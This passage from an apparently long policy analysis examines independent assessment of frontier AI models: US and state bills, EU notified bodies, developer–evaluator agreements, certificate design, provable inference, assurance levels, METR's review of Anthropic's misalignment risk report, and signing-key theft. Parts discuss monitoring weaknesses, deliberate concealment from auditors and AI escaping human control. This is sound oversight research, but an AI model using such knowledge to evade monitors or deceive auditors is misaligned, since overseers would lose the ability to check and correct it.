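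The licence covers all of the IVO's work, and nothing in the bill limits it to particular risks. Alder Testing, the invented cybersecurity evaluator, therefore could not obtain a licence for cybersecurity alone, as it could under an accreditation chain with defined scopes. It could still take on the whole assessment and subcontract the biology. The subcontractor would not need its own licence, but it would have the same obligations as Alder for its part of the work, including the rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. This arrangement would open the market to small specialist laboratories, but Alder would remain fully responsible for the report, including biology that its own staff may not be able to check.

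The bill also leaves a gap in the authority premise, because it requires the Under Secretary to publish a list of registered large developers but does not require one of licensed IVOs. Unless the Under Secretary published one anyway, an insurer would have no official place to check whether the name on a report belongs to a licensed body.

### Access, reports and the 72-hour referral

A very large developer must give its IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else the assessment reasonably requires. It may impose security measures if it tailors them narrowly to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe in its report any material limit on its access. The developer has more control over the yearly auditor's access, and may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

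The IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least once every six months. It must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A senior officer of the IVO signs the report and certifies that it is accurate and complete, that the IVO was qualified, and that it has no conflicts of interest. Sending the report to both at once makes it harder for a developer to bargain over a finding before the government learns of it, but such bargaining is still possible because the bill doesn't forbid an IVO from showing the developer a draft.

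If a report arrives on 1 March, the developer has until 15 March to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary decides. If an IVO later determines that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must submit a supplemental report within seven days.

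If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary may then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development or use for up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding.

The 72 hours run from the IVO's determination, not from the first sign of danger. An evaluator that sees worrying results on Monday and spends three weeks confirming them has not missed the deadline. Some delay is sensible, because a false alarm could shut down a product that many customers depend on. But an evaluator that fears losing its client could use the delay to avoid ever reaching a determination.

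The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from the IVO's wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the rules could not, as a matter of law, be found to have committed it. The argument for immunity is that a single catastrophe would bankrupt any evaluator, so without immunity few would enter the market and few insurers would cover them. The drawback is that a merely careless evaluator would have little to fear except losing its licence.

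### An assessment is not permission to release

The FRONTIER Act requires very large developers to undergo assessment, but they can release a model without a certificate or a favourable report. A developer that receives an adverse opinion can publish it with redactions and keep selling the model.

The penalties are mostly for procedural violations. Refusing access, failing to hire an IVO or misrepresenting its findings can cost up to $1 million per violation per day. Section 5 does not penalise a developer for declining to make a recommended correction, although the Under Secretary's regulations might address this. A $1 million penalty is about 22% of a day's revenue for a developer with revenue of $5 billion over three years, and about 0.7% for one with $50 billion in a single year.

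This design probably makes it easier to be candid with relying parties, because the IVO's report can describe weaknesses without approving or rejecting the product. But an insurer that wanted something like Pat's degree would get a long, partly redacted document and would have to draw its own conclusion.

Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the bill as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Its sponsors want to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI, one of the companies that would be examined, supports the bill. In September 2026 LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in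 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by 17 September. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### State bills

Under the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), every large frontier developer would hire a "third party verifier" each year. Until the end of 2028, it could hire anyone, provided neither had a financial stake in the other. From 1 January 2029, it could hire only verifiers accredited by a state office, which would also write the rules for revoking accreditation. The delay gives the state time to see how verifiers perform before deciding which to accredit. It also gives the early entrants, all chosen by developers, time to establish themselves before seeking accreditation.

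New York's verifier would check whether the developer follows its own framework, whether its redactions are lawful, and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk match the verifier's findings. The last check would be valuable to relying parties, most of whom know little about a developer beyond its public statements. The verifier would also publish the summary itself, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves publication to the developer. State officials, however, would see the full report only if they asked for it.

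The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), as introduced in March, comes closer to Hadfield and Clark's market. Verification is voluntary, and the reward is protection in court. If a verified model injures someone, the law presumes that the defendant is not liable, although the victim can rebut this. The presumption covers only risks that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify. Each licence names the risks it covers, so Alder could obtain one for cybersecurity alone.

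The bill departs from Hadfield and Clark by having the IVO, not the government, propose an acceptable level of risk, which the commissioner of commerce approves or rejects as part of the IVO's plan. An IVO can later change its tests, and the changes take effect as soon as it notifies the commissioner, who has six months to reject them. An IVO could therefore weaken its tests and use them to verify models for months before the commissioner rejected the changes.

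The commissioner must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified causes material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, though the commissioner may let the IVO correct the problem first. An IVO has no defence even if it had warned the developer. This is stricter than the federal bill, and perhaps too strict. An IVO that verified 100 models competently could lose its licence over one accident, so it would have a reason to accept only the safest clients.

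The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Under Minnesota's presumption, for example, an injured person would have to overcome the verdict of an evaluator the defendant had chosen. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 with support from Fathom, raised the same concern. An early version of the bill would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims.

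The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) began as a licensing scheme worded much like Minnesota's but without the legal protection. The law that Virginia passed only commissions a study.

If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would override many state rules of this kind by barring states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. New York's mandatory verifier would almost certainly fall under this ban. Minnesota's scheme might survive, since it is voluntary for developers. The bill's official *Section-by-Section Summary* names existing California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier safety as targets.

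### EU notified bodies

The European Union already has accredited private assessors, called notified bodies, for some AI systems. Member states designate them to check whether products meet EU law. Under the AI Act of 2024, they mainly assess two kinds of AI system. The first is AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, for which other EU laws already require outside assessment, such as many medical devices and some machinery. The second is certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, where the provider has not fully applied official technical standards or none exist. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system.

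General-purpose models come under a separate chapter of the Act that does not involve notified bodies. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The rules differ because a notified body checks a product against requirements for a known purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. If a manufacturer builds a diagnostic device around a frontier model, a notified body may assess the device, but its certificate would not cover the underlying model.

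The notified-body system otherwise resembles an accreditation chain. A national authority designates the body for defined types of assessment and can withdraw the designation, while the provider usually chooses and pays the body. However, if a biometric system intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs outside assessment, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body. EU lawmakers reached a conclusion similar to that of Stein and colleagues, but for sensitive users of AI rather than for sensitive tests.

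### What developers have agreed to so far

With no US law in force, the voluntary White House accord is the closest thing to a general arrangement. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates it to 29 September 2026. Stan reports that the accord had no deadlines until the December meeting. By 31 December, each company is to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and publish a timeline for technical controls. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027. By then, each company also aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

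Awkwardly, the auditors will arrive before the standards they would presumably audit against, and a company might be tempted to ask its new auditor to help write those standards.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns against this kind of overlap, because an evaluator that helped to design a company's controls is poorly placed to judge them. Desai mainly criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent review of the assessors' work.

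Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary, calls for rules on the accord's auditors. It discloses that Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Rules on qualifications would create demand for such firms and keep out cheaper rivals. The commentary is open about this interest, saying that a credible audit market would protect careful auditors from being undercut as well as protect the public. Its criticism still seems correct to the extent that the accord sets no qualifications. Desai's commercial interest is a better reason to be cautious about the proposed rules than to dismiss the criticism, since standards written around existing audit firms could exclude small research groups that know more about the models.

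The deepest access so far has come through private agreements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison fits their access but not the authority behind it, because a bank cannot send its examiners away, whereas METR is there by Anthropic's agreement.

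OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Redaction rights are one reason for doubt. Developers have legitimate secrets, including details that would help an attacker, but if the company being examined decides what to redact, readers cannot tell whether a missing paragraph described a trade secret or a weakness. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by giving the Under Secretary the full report and the final word on disputed redactions. The private agreements would need an equivalent, such as a statement by the evaluator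 that the redactions did not change its conclusions.

### Who chooses and who pays

These arrangements differ widely on who authorises evaluators, but under most of them the developer chooses an authorised evaluator and pays the fee. New York's bill forbids payment that depends on the result, as does the FRONTIER Act for its unlicensed yearly auditors. The FRONTIER Act leaves conflict-of-interest rules for licensed IVOs to the Under Secretary, so its text is stricter on this point for the auditors than for the IVOs.

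A ban on payment by result removes the most direct conflict of interest, but evaluators still have a reason to please developers who might hire them again. Suppose six very large developers are split equally among three IVOs, so that each IVO has two of them as clients. An IVO that lost one would lose half its income from these developers, whereas an accounting firm with 200 clients of equal size would lose 0.5% of its income by losing one. The accreditor could remove most of this pressure by assigning evaluators to developers and paying them from a common levy, though it would sometimes assign a poor match. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the New York and Minnesota bills provide for this. The closest provision is the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings.

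Individuals can have conflicts of interest too. New York's office could bar a verifier's employees from taking a job with a developer for some time after they leave. Minnesota's bill would require an IVO to show independence from the "artificial intelligence community" to obtain a licence, but only independence from the "industry" to keep it. If the word "community" is deliberate, the requirement could exclude almost everyone who understands the subject.

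| Arrangement | Who admits evaluators | Who pays | Who sees the full findings | Who can remove an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each developer | The developer | No rule on outside access | The developer |
| Anthropic and OpenAI agreements | Each developer | Depends on the agreement | Evaluator and developer; others may get a redacted version | The developer, by ending access |
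| FRONTIER Act, yearly auditor | Each developer, within limits on competence and financial ties | The developer, whatever the result | Developer; clauses conflict on whether the Under Secretary gets an unredacted copy | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The developer, under rules still to be written | Under Secretary and developer at the same time | Under Secretary, by revoking the licence |
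| New York A. 11636 | The developer until 2029, then a state office | The developer, whatever the result | Developer; state officials on request | The developer; from 2029 also the state office |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | Commissioner of commerce, acting through a council | Presumably the company that seeks verification | No rule on individual reports; the state gets aggregated results | Commissioner |
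| EU notified bodies | National authority | The provider | Provider and notified body; authorities on request | National authority |

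## What a certificate about an AI model can claim

An accreditor can authorize an evaluator to certify a claim but cannot give it knowledge of whether the claim is true. The knowledge premise requires the evaluator to have that knowledge, and the identity premise requires its certificate to stay tied to one unchanged model. Universities easily meet both requirements. Example University, for instance, decides who holds its degrees, and Pat is still the same person after graduation. How well an evaluator of frontier models can meet these requirements depends on the kind of claim it makes.

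### Created facts, observed facts and estimates

A created fact is true because the issuer made it true. Pat has a degree because Example University conferred it. The university could be wrong about how much Pat learned, but hardly about whether it conferred the degree.

An observed fact is something the issuer saw or measured. Alder Testing might certify that on 14 September it tested version 3 of Model M on 500 hacking tasks and that the model completed 120. Alder could have miscounted, but anyone with the same access could repeat the test.

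An estimate, such as "the risk of catastrophic misuse is low", is a judgement about something nobody has observed, often because it lies in the future.

Most familiar documents mix created facts, observations and estimates. A degree is a created fact, but employers mainly want to know whether the graduate will be good at the job, which is an estimate. A driving licence creates a permission after an examiner has observed one short drive, and the public treats it as a prediction of how someone will drive for decades. A vehicle inspection is mostly observation, since the mechanic measures the brakes on a particular day, but the pass mark is meant to ensure that the car stays safe until the next inspection, which the mechanic can't observe.

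A benchmark score depends on choices the evaluator made. A model that completes 24% of tasks in one attempt might complete 60% in ten, or with better instructions. The score is therefore an observed fact only if the certificate also records the test conditions. Any conclusion that the model cannot do the remaining tasks is an estimate.

A safety verdict is an estimate, but a law can also make it confer a legal status. Under Minnesota's bill, the developer of a verified model would get the presumption against liability even if the evaluator had misjudged the risk. "Verified" would then refer both to a status that the evaluator confers and to a judgement that may be wrong.

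Even a large test can leave a large gap between observation and estimate. Suppose Alder makes 3,000 attempts to get useful help with a biological weapon from Model M, and all of them fail. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance of 3,000 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.001. Alder can rule out a success rate above roughly 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean about 1,000 successes in a million attempts by users. The calculation assumes that attackers try the same sorts of things as Alder, whereas a determined attacker would look for something Alder had missed.

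So the knowledge premise holds for created facts, and for observed facts if the evaluator has enough access. It does not hold in the same sense for estimates, because nobody can know that a catastrophe will not happen.

### Tying a certificate to a model

An evaluator can identify a model by a hash of its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. The evaluator could instead use the model's version name, or describe the whole deployed system, including the weights, safety filters, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message). Four common changes affect these identifiers differently.

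| Change | Hash of the weights | Version name | Description of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) | Changes, unless the new weights are in a separate file | Changes only if the developer renames the model | Changes, if it covers every file of weights |
| New system prompt | Stays the same | Usually stays the same | Changes, even for a corrected typing error |
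| New tools, such as a web browser | Stays the same | Usually stays the same | Changes |
| Publication of the weights | Stays the same and matches every exact copy | Stays the same, and anyone can use it | Stays the same for the developer's service, but does not cover copies |

The hash is the most precise identifier, but it does not always track what a model can do. If the developer of Model M lets the model run code, the model may be able to test and repair its own attacks on a computer network, but the hash would stay the same. Developers also often compress weights to run a model more cheaply, which changes the hash even though the model may behave almost identically.

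If the weights are published, Alder's statement that the model completed 120 tasks on 14 September remains true, but an estimate that misuse is unlikely may immediately become wrong, because it probably relied on safety filters that someone who downloads the weights can leave out. The right identifier therefore depends on the claim. A test score needs the hash, the tools and the test conditions, while a verdict on safety needs a description of the whole system and of who can obtain the weights.

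A certificate that described the whole system would expire constantly if every change invalidated it. Brundage and colleagues propose instead that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. The evaluator would have to estimate in advance which changes matter.

### Proving which model answered

Customers who use a model over the internet never see its weights, so they cannot compute the hash. A provider could send some requests to a cheaper model without telling them. An outside evaluator also has no way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the provider serves (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

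Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a cryptographic way to close this gap. The provider publishes a commitment, a file that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then prove that the committed model produced a particular reply. The prototype, FlashProve, ran on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. According to Pogorelec, FlashProve needs about 72 times as much computation per GPU as ordinary use of the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

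Doing that for every reply would require too much computation, but an evaluation involves far fewer replies than a commercial service. Pogorelec reports that one GPU can prove about 110 tokens (pieces of words) a second. At that rate, an evaluation of 10,000 requests with 1,024 tokens each would take about 26 hours. The proofs would occupy about 188 gigabytes, at 18.78 megabytes per request.

Customers could check the deployed model by demanding proofs for a random sample of replies they had already received. If the provider used a substitute model for 5% of replies, a sample of 100 would include at least one of those replies with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. This works only if the provider cannot predict the sample and customers treat a missing proof as a failure.

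The evaluator would have to record the commitment in its certificate, since otherwise the provider could commit to a different model. The proof would still cover only the link between the weights and the replies. It would not show that Alder asked good questions, or that the model behaves the same way outside a test. The code may also differ from the mathematics. Pogorelec reports that the developers do not promise that the paper, the formally proved protocol and the running program all match.

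Hardware offers a kind of proof that takes less computation. Some chips can run a program in a protected area, called a secure enclave, and sign a statement of which program and data they loaded. If Alder's test and the developer's weights ran inside one, the chip could confirm the score without showing Alder the weights or the developer the questions. Relying parties would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume nobody had tampered with the chip. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes the practical obstacle that all parties still have to be online at the same time.

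### Credentials for AI agents

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026, including AgentDID, would apply decentralized identity to AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In general, an agent with its own DID could sign its messages, and its operator could give it credentials that name its owner, its permissions and the model it runs on. A shop could then check that an agent placing an order has a customer's permission to spend up to $200.

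The agent's signature doesn't prove that a particular model wrote the message. An operator could replace the model and keep the key, or copy the key to another program, and every signature would still be valid. A credential that names the model is only the operator's claim unless it comes with one of the proofs above.

A DID is also designed to stay the same when other things change. That helps a shop identify who is responsible for an agent, but it is a drawback for a safety certificate, because versions 3 and 4 of the model could use the same DID. Agent credentials are therefore best suited to created facts, such as ownership and permission. A safety certificate would need to include a hash or a commitment as well as the DID.

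### The four AI Assurance Levels

These proofs concern narrow facts about software. An auditor of a whole company has to rely on documents, interviews and samples, any of which could be misleading. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Typical engagement | Estimated cost | Example of a conclusion | What it can miss |
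|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; the auditor can query the model but not look inside | $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, plus documents and interviews | $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
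| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | The company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, several independent teams and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

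At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they also confirm that the model they examined is the one the company deploys, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the output. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

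AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor. An IVO that a developer paid directly would not meet AAL-3, however much access it had.

All four example conclusions are about what the auditor observed, and none is an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues intend the higher levels to give better estimates of a company's risk, but the levels differ mainly in how hard it would be for the company to deceive the auditor. Even an auditor that cannot be deceived may not know how to infer the risk from what it observes.

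### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic has published its own estimates of the risks from its models, and METR has reviewed several of these estimates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. The section makes eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that existing safeguards would probably mitigate some of the harm.

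One of these claims is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four lesser claims, each giving a different reason why such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". How strongly they support it together depends on whether they are independent. If each independently halved the odds, the four together would reduce the odds sixteenfold. If they all relied on one assumption, such as that Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in earlier models, the reduction might be only twofold.

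In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

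These positions are consistent. A doctor can believe a patient is healthy because the patient is young, while thinking the blood test was too crude to detect the disease. But someone who learned only that METR agreed would probably assume METR had endorsed Anthropic's reasoning. The heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low" in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is more accurate but leaves out METR's reason, which matters most for the next model. If the risk is low because the models are limited, a more capable model removes the main ground for the estimate, even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard in place.

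Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The review would fall below AAL-1 because that level involves testing a model. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

### Fields for a certificate that does not overstate the result

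The following certificate could record this result, which would not fit in a single "pass" or "fail" field. It includes a hash to identify the document under review.

| Field | Entry for the October review |
|---|---|
| Object | Misalignment section of Anthropic's internal August 2026 risk report, with a hash of the document |
| Models and date | The models that the section covers, as of July 2026 |
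| Kind of claim | Estimate |
| Developer's conclusion | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low |
| Evaluator's conclusion | Agrees, as a best guess |
| Evaluator's main reason | The models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training |
| Quality of the developer's case | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| Would the methods detect a higher risk? | Evaluator is not confident that they would |
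| Evidence examined | The internal report only |
| Important evidence missing from the public version | Yes: examples that suggest weaker monitoring |
| Developer's control over the text | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Assurance level | Below AAL-1 |

The object is a document because that is what METR reviewed. A document is easier to identify than a deployed model, but it can change too. METR (2026) wrote two versions of an earlier review because Anthropic revised its report on Claude Opus 4.6 between 11 February and 3 March.

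A certificate's claim also depends on which models it covers. In its updated review of another part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR limited its claims to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they did not cover Claude Mythos Preview. METR also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

Software could apply an insurer's policy to these fields. A cautious insurer might reject any estimate whose evaluator doubts that the methods would detect a higher risk, and would then reject this certificate even though METR agreed with Anthropic. Developers would prefer a certificate without the field that records such doubts, so the accreditor would have to make it compulsory. Some credential formats also let the holder reveal only selected fields, so that Pat can prove a degree without disclosing a date of birth. A developer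 could use this feature to show METR's agreement and hide its doubts, so the accreditor should require developers to show the whole certificate.

A certificate may need to give more than one verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An insurer might care only about the risk, while a regulator might care more about the threshold.

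The field for missing evidence also needs more detail than "yes" or "no". METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The greater access probably made METR's conclusions more reliable, but outsiders could check less of the reasoning, and an assurance level alone would show only the gain in reliability.

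METR's pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good template for certifying observed facts. METR (2026) lists its evidence, which included Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 business days of access to the model. It also discloses that Anthropic did not pay for the work and had a chance to edit the text. A certificate would have to keep Anthropic's scores separate from METR's own tests, because METR can certify that it received those scores but not that Anthropic measured them correctly.

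### Can anyone certify an estimate?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. If Cotra is right, a certificate of low risk would make an unsettled scientific opinion look like an inspection result.

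One reply is that professionals routinely sign estimates. Actuaries sign estimates of an insurer's future claims payments, and bank auditors give opinions on accounts that include an estimate of how many loans will go bad. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors in other industries state whether their assurance is "limited" or "reasonable", so a signature does not have to imply certainty.

The reply shows that an evaluator can honestly sign an estimate. METR knows what it believes and why, so a certificate recording those beliefs and its reservations would be true even if the risk later proved high. The reply does not show that AI evaluators' estimates are as good as those of actuaries, who have records of millions of past claims and soon learn when they are wrong.

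Evaluators of catastrophic risk will learn very slowly from outcomes whether their estimates are accurate. Suppose one evaluator puts the yearly chance that a model causes a catastrophe at 0.1%, and another puts it at 1%. If ten models run for five years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 95% under the lower estimate and 61% under the higher one. A clean record would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.6 to 1. A relying party would learn more from the evaluator's evidence and reasoning, which is why Cotra wants evidence about risk to be public. Publishing that evidence will be hard, as the redactions in METR's November assessment show.

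Insurers also differ from AI evaluators in that they have to pay claims when they underestimate a risk. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would usually spare a careless IVO that cost.

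## When an issuer's signing key is stolen

The correction premise requires that an issuer can repair the damage after a theft and that relying parties hear about it. Theft should be easier to repair than unreliable judgement, but the 2011 attack on the Dutch company DigiNotar shows that the repair can still fail.

### The attack on DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company that issues web certificates, and browsers worldwide accepted its signature. It also issued certificates for legally binding electronic signatures and for Dutch government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the official investigation, reconstructs what happened.

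On 17 June 2011 an intruder got in through two public web servers running outdated software, and by 1 July had reached the protected network that held the company's eight signing servers. Between 10 and 20 July the intruder issued at least 531 false web certificates in the names of Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA and others.

On 19 July DigiNotar restored an automatic check that had stopped working, and the check flagged web certificates missing from the company's records. DigiNotar revoked the ones it could find, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the attack. But it had missed a web certificate for Google, whose serial number was recorded only in a database file that had disappeared from the server.

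From 4 August, attackers used that web certificate on a large scale to redirect people trying to reach Google to a fraudulent copy of the site, which their browsers accepted as genuine. Many browsers also checked with DigiNotar's status service whether the certificate was still valid. The service returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses, because the standard response to an unknown serial number was not "revoked". About 95% of the addresses were in Iran. The number of victims can only be roughly estimated from the number of addresses, since people can share an address or use several. The attackers could probably read victims' email, and could then have used it to reset passwords on other services.

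The public found out on 28 August, when a customer of an Iranian internet provider posted a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Unlike other browsers, Chrome had an extra check for Google's own web certificates. DigiNotar had first found false web certificates 40 days before that post. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists the company's failure to report the attack promptly to customers or the government as a major issue. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

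DigiNotar therefore met neither part of the premise. It did not tell relying parties about the compromise, and it could not have told them everything because it did not know what its keys had signed.

### Keeping the key in hardware

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs documents on request without releasing the key. A thief can't copy the key to use it elsewhere, but can still get documents signed by controlling a computer that is allowed to send requests to the device. DigiNotar's intruder could use the keys this way.

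An employee had to activate each key with a smartcard and a PIN code. But several keys seem to have been always active, because the servers automatically signed regular lists of revoked certificates. DigiNotar had no record of when the smartcards were in the device. The card for a set of payment certificates had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues could rule out misuse only for the keys it activated.

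An evaluator of AI models could easily keep its certificate key in a vault, since it might sign only a few certificates a month. It would need a separate key for routine automatic signatures so that the certificate key could stay offline.

### Rotation and pre-rotation

Key rotation means replacing a signing key and publishing the new verification key. Once relying parties learn of the change, a thief can no longer use the old key to sign anything they will accept as new. Rotating keys on a regular schedule also limits the damage from thefts that nobody notices. If an issuer rotates every 90 days, a thief who copies the key on day 10 has 80 days to use it.

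An issuer's current key often authorises its own replacement, so a thief who has it can also replace it and lock the real issuer out.

Pre-rotation closes this gap. It is central to KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure), a design for identifiers whose owners manage their own keys. Trust over IP's *KERI specification* (2026) sets out a procedure that, for a single key, works as follows:

1. The issuer creates two pairs of keys, one for current use and one for later. It publishes the current verification key K₁ and a hash of the next one, H(K₂).
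2. It signs with the current key and locks the next one away unused.
3. To rotate, it reveals K₂, signs the change with the matching signing key, and publishes the hash of a third key, H(K₃).
4. Relying parties compute the hash of K₂ and check that it equals the one published in step 1.

Someone who steals the current key can forge certificates but cannot take over the identifier, because nobody can work back from the hash to K₂. The method also helps against a sudden advance in code-breaking, because an attacker who could calculate a signing key from its verification key would still have only a hash of the next verification key.

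Pre-rotation does not stop someone who steals the next key before the issuer has used it, because the thief can publish a valid rotation first. Relying parties keep the first version they see, so the issuer's later rotation looks fraudulent to them. According to Trust over IP, the loss of control may be irreversible, since KERI has no administrator who can override the keys.

KERI does allow one identifier to depend on a senior identifier, whose owner must also approve a key rotation for it to be valid. If an accreditor held the senior identifier, it could help an evaluator recover from such a theft. But the accreditor could also block legitimate rotations, so the evaluator would give up some of the independence that decentralized identifiers are supposed to provide.

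### Requiring several signers

Another defence is to require at least k of n key holders to sign. In a threshold signature scheme, each holder has a share of one key, and any k of them can together produce a single ordinary signature. KERI achieves a similar result by counting separate signatures, which can have different weights. In one of its examples, three main keys count for 1/2 each and two reserve keys for 1/4 each, and the signatures must add up to at least 1. Any two main keys are enough, as are one main key and both reserve keys.

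The choice of k balances the risk of theft against the risk of loss. Suppose that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in any year and, separately, a 5% chance of being lost.

| Rule | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that the issuer cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 keys | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 keys | About 0.01% | 14% |

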